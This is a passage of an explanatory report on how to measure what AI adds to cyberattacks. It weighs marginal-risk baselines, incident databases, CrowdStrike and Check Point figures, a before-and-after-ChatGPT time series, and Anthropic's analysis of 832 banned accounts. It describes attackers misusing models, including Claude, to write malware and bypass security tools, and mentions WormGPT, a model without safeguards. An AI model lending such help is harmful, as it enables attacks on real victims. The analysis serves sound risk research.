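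3. Describe the existing defenses. Companies search their own software with the same tools, pay outsiders who report flaws, and put several layers of protection around important systems.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those tools and defenses. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for it, but it was unclear whether these used open models.
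5. Consider how easily people could defend against any new risk. Language models can make fuzzers more thorough, for example, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. Here the main assumptions were that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improved models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defense.

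For this use, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. Using the same six steps, they found that open models added considerable risk of sexual images being made without the subject's consent, and that good defenses were hard to imagine. People could already make these images in Photoshop, but doing it with an open model adapted to a particular person took much less skill. So the existence of an older tool doesn't by itself show that a new one adds little risk.

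They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. They stressed that these studies were not necessarily wrong, but could not by themselves show that open models had increased the danger. In its summary of the paper, Stanford's AI institute, HAI, calls one MIT study "a cautionary tale" about leaving out the comparison with closed models or web search.

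The low rating for the search for flaws dates from February 2024 and needs another look. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in AI hacking ability since it began testing. The jumps were in closed models, so they don't directly contradict a finding about open ones. But they cast some doubt on the assumption that better models would leave the balance between attack and defense roughly unchanged, and open models were only months behind closed ones before the jumps. Kapoor and colleagues stated that assumption explicitly, so a reader can see which part of the analysis to redo.

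The framework has other limits, which its creators acknowledge. It leaves out the benefits of releasing a model, so it can't show whether a release is worthwhile. It also covers only the kinds of misuse that somebody has already thought of.

### Small steps and moving baselines

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review commissioned by governments, endorsed marginal risk as a way to keep restrictions in proportion to the danger. But it added that companies or regulators first need to set a fixed limit on the total risk they will tolerate. Otherwise, many small increases could add up to a large one without anybody objecting.

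Suppose that each new AI model helps the phishing campaign catch 10 percent more victims than the one before. Each increase is small, but after ten releases the campaign catches about 259 people instead of 100. The attributable fraction is then over 60 percent compared with the kit, but only 9 percent compared with the previous model.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes a choice between a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, and a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Its review of company safety policies found that developers were inconsistent about which one they meant. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that safety policies are especially valuable for models that are more than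 "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". That wording leaves unclear whether last year's AI models count as existing tools.

Some companies go further and use their competitors' models as the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that by October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organizations with published safety frameworks mentioned some version of this. For instance, OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic reserved a similar right, arguing that its own contribution to the risk would then be "small". Meta's critical threshold was the hardest to reach, because it applied only if a catastrophe "would not occur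 without this particular model".

The reasoning is plausible, since one company's safeguards do little good if attackers can get the same help from another company's model. But it lets the least careful company set the standard for everyone else. Williams and colleagues compare it to an aircraft manufacturer asking a regulator for looser safety rules because a competitor has caused more deaths. European rail and transport rules also compare new systems with existing ones, but they require a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art, which keeps standards from falling.

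*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also objects to comparing each downloadable model with the last one, because a mistake in one release permanently raises the baseline for the next. A company can shut off a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* argues more bluntly that the concept of marginal risk serves to excuse unacceptable risks. It reasons that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be at least about a tenth of the total.

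These are good objections to using marginal risk as the only test for releasing a model, but not to using it to measure what AI added to an attack, which requires a comparison. People rarely make that comparison. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, says that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models, almost three years after Kapoor and colleagues called for this.

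### "The techniques are old, so there is no uplift"

AI-assisted attackers mostly use methods that defenders have known for years, as skeptics often point out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* agrees that AI has mainly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger, and has seldom created new ones. The use of known methods doesn't mean that AI has made no difference.

Suppose ten criminals know how to run a phishing campaign and each tricks 100 people. If AI makes the work so easy that thirty people can do it equally well with the same techniques, the number of victims rises from 1,000 to 3,000. Cybercrime grew in much the same way when sellers began renting out old methods to people who couldn't have used them before.

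*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), calls these two effects "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, and "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster or more numerous. The researchers argue that the main danger from AI is a sharp drop in the time or expertise needed for stages that used to require a lot of either. Finding an unknown flaw in software, for example, can take an expert months. They propose tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists track inflation with a basket of groceries, and measuring how long AI takes for each stage compared with a person or a non-AI tool.

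Making part of an attack faster or cheaper matters only if that part was holding attackers back. ZMap already scans the internet so fast that a faster AI scanner would probably produce no extra victims. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore look for bottlenecks, the stages at which attacks are slow, expensive or likely to fail. They drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to choose which attacks to study, then gave 50 hacking challenges to an early version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. It solved 11, and they concluded that the AI of the time mostly helped attackers with speed and scale. Their method is still useful, though the model is now long out of date.

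In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that analysts need to consider whether criminals would adopt a model and how much damage they could do with it, as well as what the model can do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk from language models used as hackers' assistants as moderate, partly because the models offered only limited practical advantages.

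The skeptics have a point that if the techniques are old, the old protections should still work against them, provided defenders can keep up with the number and speed of the attacks.

### "AI was used, so there was uplift"

However, the use of AI in an attack doesn't prove that it made a difference. The attacker may have substituted AI for another tool that would have worked equally well. If the AI-written phishing messages had caught 100 people, the same number as the kit, there would be 100 victims of an AI-enabled attack but no uplift in victims. Criminals may well use a chatbot because it is convenient, as office workers do, and get no better results than before.

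However, attackers would not always have used a substitute that is on the market. Williams and colleagues consider a company that relaxes its safeguards because a rival's equally capable model already has weaker ones. For this not to increase misuse, they argue, criminals must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider it questionable that criminals would always know about the rival's model and be able to switch, and unlikely that having a second model would never help.

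The same conditions help test claims that a phishing kit could have replaced an AI. A beginner may not know which forum sells kits, or may be unable to set one up, so p0 could be close to zero even though excellent kits exist. A more experienced criminal may use the kit for the fake login page and the AI for the messages, and trick more people than with either alone. The baseline is then still the kit alone, and the uplift is whatever the AI adds to it.

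Measuring each AI model's uplift separately can understate what AI adds, because one model can substitute for another. Suppose either of two models could have written the messages that caught 150 people. Without one, the criminal would have used the other and caught just as many, so each model's uplift is zero. Without either, the criminal would have gone back to the kit and caught 100, so the two models together added 50 victims.

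Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at their mine. Some legal systems still hold all the owners liable. Meta's threshold has the same weakness as the owners' defense. If two models are equally dangerous, removing one leaves the other, so neither can meet the condition that the catastrophe "would not occur" without it. To learn what AI as a whole adds to cyberattacks, an analyst has to consider what would happen without any of the models.

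### Attacks that AI replaces or makes room for

Criminals have limited time, so an increase in one kind of crime may reduce another. Suppose that without AI, a criminal would have 100 phishing victims and another 40 from a fake voucher shop. AI makes phishing more profitable, so the criminal closes the shop and has 150 phishing victims. A study of phishing alone would find an uplift of 50 victims, but the total rises by only 10, from 140 to 150, because the criminal no longer defrauds 40 people through the shop.

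Displacement can also hide some of the harm. If the AI saves the criminal two days a week, they might keep the first voucher shop and open a second with another 40 victims. The total would then be 230 victims instead of 140, an uplift of 90, but the study of phishing would still report an uplift of 50. The extra 40 also wouldn't appear in any count of AI-enabled attacks if the criminal ran the second shop without AI.

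Defenders can also shift crime from one method to another. Better email filters might push fraudsters toward phone calls, where a cloned voice is useful. A rise in AI-assisted phone fraud would then partly replace email fraud. Measuring the overall effect would require following everything a group of criminals does, and hardly anyone outside the police has such data. Most estimates of uplift therefore apply to one kind of attack, and their sum could be too high or too low.

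### When ordinary tools contain AI

A no-AI baseline was easy to imagine in 2022, but it has become harder as companies have built AI into search engines, word processors and programming tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that researchers sometimes limit the group without AI to "2023 level online resources". Even then, participants may come across AI-generated answers in a search engine or ask a chatbot for help at home.

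Such leaks make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose researchers measure the uplift in the phishing campaign, and half of the no-AI group secretly uses AI. The secret users succeed 0.15 percent of the time and the rest 0.10 percent, so the group averages 0.125 percent. The measured uplift is half of the real one, and the attributable fraction falls from one third to one sixth.

Some researchers avoid this problem by using data from before attackers widely used AI. Murray and colleagues built their baseline mostly from such data. They argue that any AI those attackers had was too weak to matter much, since as late as May 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5 percent of the hacking exercises in the Cybench test. This kind of baseline largely excludes the effect of AI, but it becomes less realistic each year as defenses, prices and targets change.

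"Without AI" can also refer to two worlds. In one, generative AI was never invented, and kit makers might have kept improving their templates while gangs might have hired more translators. In the other, AI exists but disappears tomorrow. Criminals who started out with chatbots would then lack skills they had never learned, and might do worse than their predecessors did in 2022. p0 could therefore be lower in the second world, which would make the uplift larger for the same AI-assisted attacks.

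*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that developers currently compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and their competitors' models. Without a shared baseline, two companies could test equally dangerous models and report very different marginal risks. The most practical remedy is probably to set the baseline at a specific date. A baseline such as "the tools available in November 2022" is clear and stays the same from year to year, and a company can also report a comparison with current tools.

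Setting a date for the baseline also helps when criminal products themselves contain AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes underground markets that sell ready-made AI tools to attackers. An analyst who uses the best phishing kit of 2026 as the baseline may well be comparing one language model with another. If both catch the same number of people, the newer model has added nothing over the other, but the comparison can't show how many of those people the best kit of 2022 would have caught.

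## Do attack counts and incident databases show an AI effect?

So far, no count of attacks or incidents separates AI's effect from other causes well enough to show how much AI has added to cyberattacks, or to show that it has added little. Security companies count attacks every year, and two public databases collect reports of harm involving AI. A sharp rise in these totals since ChatGPT's release could be a sign of AI's effect, but the totals also rise when victims report more, security products detect more, or journalists mention AI more often. Nobody can observe the attacks that the same criminals would have made without AI, so there is no direct comparison to make.

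### The two incident databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on contributors who send in news articles, legal filings, academic papers and social media posts. Human editors group the items about one event into a single entry. An event qualifies if someone alleges that an AI system played a part in a harm or near harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database held 1,460 incidents in mid-2026. It had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read rather than searching systematically.

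The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is larger and mostly automatic. A news service supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort them into incidents, in which AI led directly or indirectly to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. In mid-2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up article a week later can create a second incident for the same event. It also includes many articles about general trends.

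These habits can greatly inflate a count. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three individual cases remained.

Neither database has a field for what would have happened without the AI. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists the AIID's core fields as an ID, title, description, date, alleged deployer, harmed parties and AI system. Editors can add labels but do so inconsistently. One optional labeling scheme requires a direct link between the AI system's behavior and the harm, which is the closest the database comes to a test of cause. But a chatbot-written email that tricks someone out of a password would meet that requirement even if an old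 template would have fooled the same person.

### 1,968 attacks a week

The OECD's entry *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Surge Globally, Increasing Harm to Organizations* (January 27, 2026) shows how ordinary attacks can be recorded as an AI incident. According to its summary, organizations worldwide faced a record 1,968 attacks per week in 2025, 70 percent more than in 2023, because attackers were using AI and automation. This counts as an incident, according to a note below the summary, because the AI systems' "development and use have directly led to these harms". The site marks both the summary and the note as AI-generated and warns readers not to treat them as the OECD's official views.

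The number comes from the security company Check Point (2026) and is the average number of attacks of all kinds per organization per week. Check Point linked the increase to attackers' growing use of "automation and AI", but its announcement doesn't estimate how many of the attacks involved AI. So the OECD's software recorded a company's explanation for a trend as an established cause.

An average of 1,968 attacks a week is about one every five minutes. No organization could keep working if many of them succeeded, so nearly all must have failed. Scripts and botnets could already produce huge numbers of failed attempts before 2022, and the total also depends on what Check Point's products detect and log as an attack.

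Press coverage made the claim stronger. The SecurityBrief New Zealand headline *AI drives 70% surge in weekly cyber attacks in 2025* (2026) presents AI as the only cause and reports two years of growth as one. A 70 percent increase over two years averages about 30 percent a year.

The count has also gone down at times. According to an unsigned summary of data from Check Point Research, organizations faced an average of 1,995 attacks a week in March 2026, 5 percent fewer than in March 2025. Neither the earlier increase nor this decrease is good evidence of how AI affected the number of attacks.

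A stricter database would probably have left the entry out. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a dataset built from news reports, counts an article as an incident only if it names a specific actor, a type of event, an AI system, and a time or place. Articles about AI risks in general go into a separate category. The OECD's monitor counts a year of attacks on organizations worldwide as one incident, the same as a single scam. Another of its entries, *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers*, treats Anthropic's whole study of 832 banned accounts as one incident.

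### CrowdStrike's 89 percent

The monitor also contains the OECD's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Surge, Slashing Breakout Times to Under 30 Minutes*, whose summary describes "an 89% surge in AI-enabled cyberattacks". The figure comes from the *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) by CrowdStrike, an American security company, which reported 89 percent more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024. An adversary is a group that the company tracks, so the figure appears to count all attacks by groups that CrowdStrike believes use AI, including any carried out without it. The MIT paper on ransomware used the same method when it counted all of LockBit's incidents.

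CrowdStrike's data on PUNK SPIDER, the most active ransomware group of 2025, support this reading. The company saw 198 intrusions by the group that year, 134 percent more than in 2024. A chart of AI threats in the same report also shows a 134 percent increase, so the chart seems to include every PUNK SPIDER intrusion, whether or not investigators found any sign of AI.

CrowdStrike has good evidence of AI use in some cases. The malware LAMEHUG contained prompts for a language model. The ransomware strains FunkLocker and RALord shared encryption flaws typical of templates from WormGPT, a model without safeguards. The group PUNK SPIDER used scripts written by Google's Gemini to steal passwords from backup software. In other cases, CrowdStrike judges only that a group "likely" used AI.

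However, the report's chapter on AI doesn't explain how much evidence CrowdStrike required before giving a group the label, or whether the same groups made up the total in both years. If CrowdStrike had labeled ten equally active groups in 2024 and fifteen in 2025, the total would have risen by half without any group attacking more often.

Busy groups are also easier to identify as AI users. Suppose every group uses AI equally often, and each intrusion has a 2 percent chance of leaving a recognizable trace, such as a script that looks machine-written. Investigators would find at least one trace for about a third of the groups that carried out 20 intrusions, but for 98 percent of those that carried out 200. The groups labeled as AI users would then be mostly the busiest ones, which probably include many that had just grown quickly. A growth rate for the unlabeled groups would help a little,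 but CrowdStrike doesn't give one alongside the 89 percent.

Most retellings did not distinguish between attacks and groups. CrowdStrike (2026) itself wrote "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%" in the headline of its announcement, although the text refers to adversaries. In the trade press, ASIS International's *Attackers Increasingly Use AI To Target Trust, CrowdStrike Finds* described an increase in attacks "where the attackers leveraged AI". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* first reported that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in number, then gave the accurate wording in the next paragraph.

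CrowdStrike's written assessment is more restrained than its headline. The company judges that AI has mainly improved established methods, and that moderately resourced groups such as PUNK SPIDER probably benefit most. If this is correct, AI has made attackers more capable, but the 89 percent figure doesn't measure that effect.

### Reporting, exposure and harm

Mengesha and colleagues, one of whom works for the organization that maintains the AIID, argue that a raw count of incidents mixes at least three things. The first is exposure, meaning how many people, systems or uses could be harmed. The count also depends on how often exposure leads to harm, and on how much of the harm anyone reports. As a formula:

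Recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harm reported

Suppose criminals send a million AI-written phishing messages and trick 1,000 people, 5 percent of whom report it. That makes 50 reports. The next year, they send two million messages and trick 1,500 people, and 8 percent report it, perhaps because news coverage has raised awareness of such scams. Reports have risen by 140 percent to 120, although there are only 50 percent more victims and each message is 25 percent less likely to trick someone.

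A reporting rate of 5 percent is realistic. Mengesha and colleagues cite research, based on surveys from 2005 to 2017, which found that about 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud in the US complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. When so few victims complain, a small change in their willingness to do so can change the count a lot.

Incident databases miss many more cases because each case must pass six steps to be included. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize AI's part in it, keep a record and disclose it. The database's maintainers then have to find the report and judge it to be within scope. If half of the remaining cases passed each step, only one in 64 would reach the database. For cyberattacks, recognizing AI's part is probably the hardest step.

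To separate these factors, Mengesha and colleagues start with a precise question: among a certain group exposed to a certain danger, how many suffer a certain harm in a given period? They then estimate harm and exposure for two periods and see which grew faster. They sort the evidence for each estimate into four tiers:

1. **Direct measurement.** An authoritative source, such as a register of vehicle crashes, gives the number.
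2. **Proxies.** No source is complete, so the analyst combines partial ones. Incident databases can supply a minimum for the amount of harm.
3. **Expert judgment.** Public data can't support even a rough estimate, so specialists suggest a plausible range.
4. **Abstention.** The experts can't agree, or the top of their range is more than a hundred times the bottom, so the analyst declines to give an estimate.

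Mengesha and colleagues' analysis of self-driving cars shows why exposure matters. US companies reported 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose faster, from 57 million miles to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.4. The researchers call this trend "mitigating" because exposure rose while harm per exposure fell. If both had risen, they would have called it "escalating".

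To account for errors, the analyst also gives each estimate a range. A computer then draws thousands of random values from these ranges and classifies the trend for each draw. For self-driving cars, the "mitigating" label received a weight of 91 percent.

This works for cars because companies must report crashes and can count miles. But attackers don't disclose how many attacks they attempt, and many failed attacks go unreported.

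### AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms

Mengesha and colleagues tried the same method on cyberattacks. They asked how many financial firms with at least 1,000 employees suffered data breaches from AI-enabled attacks, and compared November 2023 to October 2024 with the following twelve months. They counted an attack as AI-enabled if the attacker used AI in any way.

A language model searched the AIID and found one full match in the first period and two in the second. The OECD's monitor had three and then four. One extra entry in each database therefore doubled the AIID count and raised the OECD count by a third. The search software's rule was to abstain if either period had fewer than three matches, as both did in the AIID.

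They next tried Verizon's annual breach reports as a proxy, with these results:

| Breaches recorded by Verizon | Nov 2023–Oct 2024 | Nov 2024–Oct 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large financial and insurance firms | 117 | 50 |
| Financial and insurance firms of unknown size | 648 | 892 |
| All financial and insurance firms | 927 | 1,300 |

Breaches at large firms fell 57 percent, while breaches in the whole sector rose 40 percent. Mengesha and colleagues suspect the fall at large firms is mostly noise, caused partly by changes in which organizations gave Verizon data. The sizes of some firms are also unknown, which could hide a trend in either direction. Nearly all the recorded incidents at large firms were confirmed breaches, probably because firms handle less serious attacks internally and never report them to Verizon's sources.

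None of these figures shows which breaches involved AI. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks on the sector now involve AI. This may be reasonable under their broad definition, but it makes the number of AI-enabled attacks almost the same as the number of sophisticated attacks, and leaves few sophisticated attacks without AI for comparison.

Exposure was even harder to estimate, because it would have to include failed and undetected attacks. There are perhaps 1,500 to 2,500 financial firms of this size in the world, but that doesn't show how often criminals attack them. Mengesha and colleagues think that the number of attacks and the use of AI probably increased, but they could not quantify either trend, so they abstained. They suggest that government authorities may be able to do better, since financial firms must report breaches to them. They also abstained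 on investment scams that use deepfakes (realistic AI-generated video, images or voices).

Their abstention is not evidence that AI adds little. Suppose large financial firms would suffer 100 breaches a year without AI, and that the attackers behind 20 of these start using it and cause 25 instead. That would be substantial uplift for those attackers, but the total would rise only to 105, and nobody could detect that increase in data that swing by 40 or 50 percent from one year to the next.

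Even with better data, the method could not show how much harm the same criminals would have done without AI. It compares AI-enabled attacks in one year with those in the next, so it could show only whether they had become more harmful.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Comparing attacks before and after ChatGPT's release comes closer to estimating what would have happened without AI, because few criminals had generative AI before then. But the comparison has to account for how attacks were already changing. If phishing victims rose from 100 in 2022 to 150 in 2023, and had also risen by half the year before, the 2023 increase could be the earlier trend continuing rather than an effect of AI.

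A control group that AI should hardly affect also helps. Password guessing by old botnets might serve, since a chatbot doesn't make a fixed list of passwords work any better. If reports of phishing and password guessing both rose by half, the likely explanation is something that affected both crimes, such as better detection. Even with a good control group, the analyst has to rule out other causes that affected only phishing at about the same time, such as a popular new phishing kit.

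Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, attempted a comparison of this kind with two sets of public reports. AbuseIPDB collects reports of internet addresses that people or security systems have linked to malicious activity, and Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams. Luu and Samuel used an interrupted time series, a method that fits a straight line to the data before an event and checks whether the level or slope changes afterward. Their model was:

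Weekly reports = β0 + β1 × time + β2 × after launch + β3 × time since launch + error

Here β1 is the earlier trend, β2 is the sudden jump at ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022, and β3 is the change in slope after it. Both datasets showed a large jump:

| | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Jan 2022–Oct 2023 | Jan 2021–Oct 2023 |
| Earlier trend, per week | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Jump at launch | 1.12 million | 722 |
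| 95 percent range for the jump | 625,000 to 1.61 million | 416 to 1,028 |
| Change in slope, per week | −16,670 | +10.2 |

At the time of the launch, the earlier trend predicted about 4.6 million AbuseIPDB reports and 950 Chainabuse reports a week, so the jumps were about 24 percent and 76 percent. Both remained statistically significant when Luu and Samuel used a second model that allowed for similarity between neighboring weeks. For Chainabuse, that model also adjusted for the price of Bitcoin, since higher prices might attract more scammers.

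These results show that reports increased around the end of 2022, but it is much less clear whether ChatGPT was the reason. Luu and Samuel say that a control series would strengthen such an analysis, but they don't report one. They also urge caution about causality, although elsewhere they present the results as supporting claims about AI's harmful effects.

The timing of the increase on AbuseIPDB is odd for an effect of AI. Criminals would probably have needed some time to learn what ChatGPT could do and build it into their work, so reports of attacks should have grown gradually. Instead, they jumped and then leveled off. Weekly reports were rising by 14,110 a week before the launch and fell by about 2,560 a week after the jump. Compared with a continuation of the earlier trend, the model's estimate of the extra reports shrank from 1.12 million a week to roughly 330,000 by late October 2023.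 The changes in slope are uncertain, but they don't suggest that the effect grew as more criminals adopted AI. The Chainabuse data fit gradual adoption better, because the extra reports kept increasing, although this increase was no longer statistically significant in the second model.

The AbuseIPDB data begin only 11 months before ChatGPT's launch, so they include no earlier December to compare with the one that followed. A seasonal increase or a change in who reports would therefore look like an effect of ChatGPT. Companies can connect their security systems to AbuseIPDB and send reports automatically, so a few large new users might add many reports without any increase in attacks.

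The total of 464 million reported addresses is also hard to interpret, because it presumably counts many addresses more than once. That many different addresses would equal more than a tenth of the 4.3 billion in IPv4.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt on November 11, 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release. Its collapse, rather than AI, could have increased reports of cryptocurrency scams by giving scammers new, anxious victims and making other people more likely to report suspicious schemes. Adjusting for the price of Bitcoin would not remove either effect.

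A better study could divide AbuseIPDB's reports by type. If ChatGPT helped attackers in 2022 and 2023, it should have helped most with writing, so reports of phishing should have risen more than reports of port scanning, which software had automated long before. If phishing reports had risen 40 percent and scanning reports 30 percent, most of the increase would probably have come from something other than AI. Researchers could also repeat the analysis with made-up launch dates, such as August 2022, to see how often a large jump appears when nothing in particular happened.

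### Faster attackers

CrowdStrike also reports breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to others on the network. The average for criminal intrusions fell to 29 minutes in 2025. In CrowdStrike's announcement, Adam Meyers, its head of counter adversary operations, called breakout time "the clearest signal of how intrusion has changed" and said that AI was speeding up attackers.

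The table includes figures from before ChatGPT. It also shows the share of CrowdStrike's detections that involved no malware, usually because the intruder logged in with stolen credentials or used the victim's own software.

| Year | Average breakout time | Detections without malware |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 minutes | 62% |
| 2022 | 84 minutes | 71% |
| 2023 | 62 minutes | 75% |
| 2024 | 48 minutes | 79% |
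| 2025 | 29 minutes | 82% |

Breakout time was already falling before ChatGPT came out, so AI can't be responsible for the whole decline. If it had kept falling by 14 minutes a year, as it did from 2021 to 2022, it would have reached 42 minutes in 2025, or about 53 if it had kept falling by the same percentage. The actual figure was lower than both, so attackers may have sped up more than the old trend predicted, though projections from two years of data are little more than guesses.

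Attackers' use of stolen credentials and built-in software is one explanation other than AI for the fall in breakout time, because an intruder who logs in as an employee can often move around without setting off alarms. The share of detections without malware rose quickly from 51 percent in 2020 until 2022, and more slowly afterward. This could help explain the early fall in breakout time, but it doesn't obviously explain why the fall continued so steeply.

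CrowdStrike's example of a very fast intrusion needed no AI, as far as its description shows. A group called CHATTY SPIDER persuaded an employee of a US law firm to grant access through Microsoft's Quick Assist. The group then downloaded an ordinary file transfer program and was trying to steal data within four minutes of getting in. When a firewall blocked the transfer, the group switched to Google Drive.

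Better defenses can also lower the average breakout time, because an intruder caught on the first machine is not counted in it. Suppose four intruders need 10, 20, 60 and 120 minutes to break out. The average is about 53 minutes. If defenders learn to catch anyone who takes longer than 90 minutes, the slowest intruder is no longer counted and the average falls to 30 minutes, even though no attacker got faster.

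The time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack raises similar problems. CrowdStrike reports that groups linked to China used some new flaws within days of disclosure in 2025. This can't be compared with the NCSC's 2023 figure of a week to show a trend, because the NCSC figure describes how soon exploit code became available to criminals, not how soon a few capable groups attacked.

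Some attackers exploit flaws before they are publicly disclosed. CrowdStrike counted 42 percent more such flaws than in 2024 and described the increase as part of a trend lasting several years. In its announcement, however, the company wrote that "42% of vulnerabilities were exploited before public disclosure", which is a much more alarming claim because it gives a share of all vulnerabilities instead of an increase. These attacks can also affect any average of the time from disclosure to exploitation, since an analyst may count that time as zero or negative, or leave the attacks out.

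AI could well be shortening this time now, even if the older statistics can't show it. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes NOVA, an automated system from the security company Palo Alto Networks that examined 3,915 open-source projects in two months. It confirmed 14,090 flaws, 99.4 percent of them previously unreported. Attackers with a similar system could find flaws much faster.

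But defenders' use of AI also makes future comparisons harder. Every flaw that a system like NOVA finds needs a patch, and companies were already falling behind on patches in 2025. If the backlog grows, criminals without AI will have more unpatched flaws to exploit, and the number of successful attacks could rise for that reason alone. Researchers could look for AI's effect on attackers by comparing flaws that have published, working exploit code with flaws that don't. AI should save attackers much more time on flaws without published code, so a faster fall in the time to exploitation for those flaws would be better evidence than a fall in the overall average.

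## What do AI companies' records of banned accounts show?

A company that runs an AI model can read what attackers asked the model to do, which an investigator in a victim's office usually can't. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish misuse reports based on these records. Most of the attackers in the reports wanted help with well-known techniques, though Google now also describes attackers who deploy autonomous teams of AI agents. The records cover only people who used AI, so they can't show how well those people would have done without it.

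### Anthropic's 832 accounts

In June 2026, Anthropic published a study by Guru and colleagues of 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using its model Claude in malicious cyber activity. Anthropic had found the accounts through automated safeguards and internal investigations. It banned other accounts for the same reason in that period, but the study includes only those with enough detail to compare with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of attack techniques.

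The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched the techniques in the summary to entries in the catalog. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. Each observation seems to represent one account using one technique, no matter how often, because the average of about 17 observations per account is close to the median of 16 techniques. If so, someone who asked for malware every day for a month would count the same as someone who asked once.

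Choosing well-documented accounts probably inflated the number of techniques per account, so the typical misuser may have tried fewer than 16. If Anthropic banned someone after a single suspicious question, the researchers would have had little to match to the catalog and would probably have left that account out.

Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare for an attack. Writing malware was a particularly common use, involving 560 accounts, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

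| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 54.9% |
| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program | 30.3% |
| Moving between machines in a victim's network | 6.5% |

The last row, which security analysts call lateral movement, covers only 54 accounts. The count could be low even if AI is very helpful inside a network, because most people who write malware probably never get into a company's network and so have no reason to ask for that help. The 54 would be 90 percent of those who could have used the help if only 60 of the 832 got that far, but 9 percent if 600 did. Anthropic often can't see whether an attacker got in, so it is hard to know which figure is closer to the truth.

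Choosing the next step inside a network was the part of an ordinary attack that older tools had automated least. Attackers' use of Claude moved slightly in that direction during the year. Between the first and second halves, its use to find user accounts on a compromised network rose 8.9 percent and its use for automated data theft rose 6.2 percent. Its use for phishing fell 8.6 percent, and its use to develop malware and other tools fell 12 percent.

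### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points, covers how clearly the person intended harm, how skilled they were and how they tried to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability, up to 35 points, covers the model's ability to enable the harm requested. It also includes the interface, with more points for coding agents and other interfaces that make it easy to automate actions.
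- Impact, up to 30 points, covers the actual or potential consequences.

Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any of them is missing. Anthropic adds them instead, so that an account can still get attention when one part is missing or unknown. Guru and colleagues give the example of a beginner who, while experimenting with a coding agent, accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. The beginner means no harm, so the threat score is 0 and multiplying gives a risk of 0. If the account scored 30 for vulnerability and 25 for impact, adding would give 55, and somebody would know to look at it. Adding also keeps a person who has built working malware but has no known victim from scoring 0.

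A sum works well for this purpose but measures uplift poorly. In principle, an account could score 65 without any help from the model if it received the maximum scores for threat and impact.

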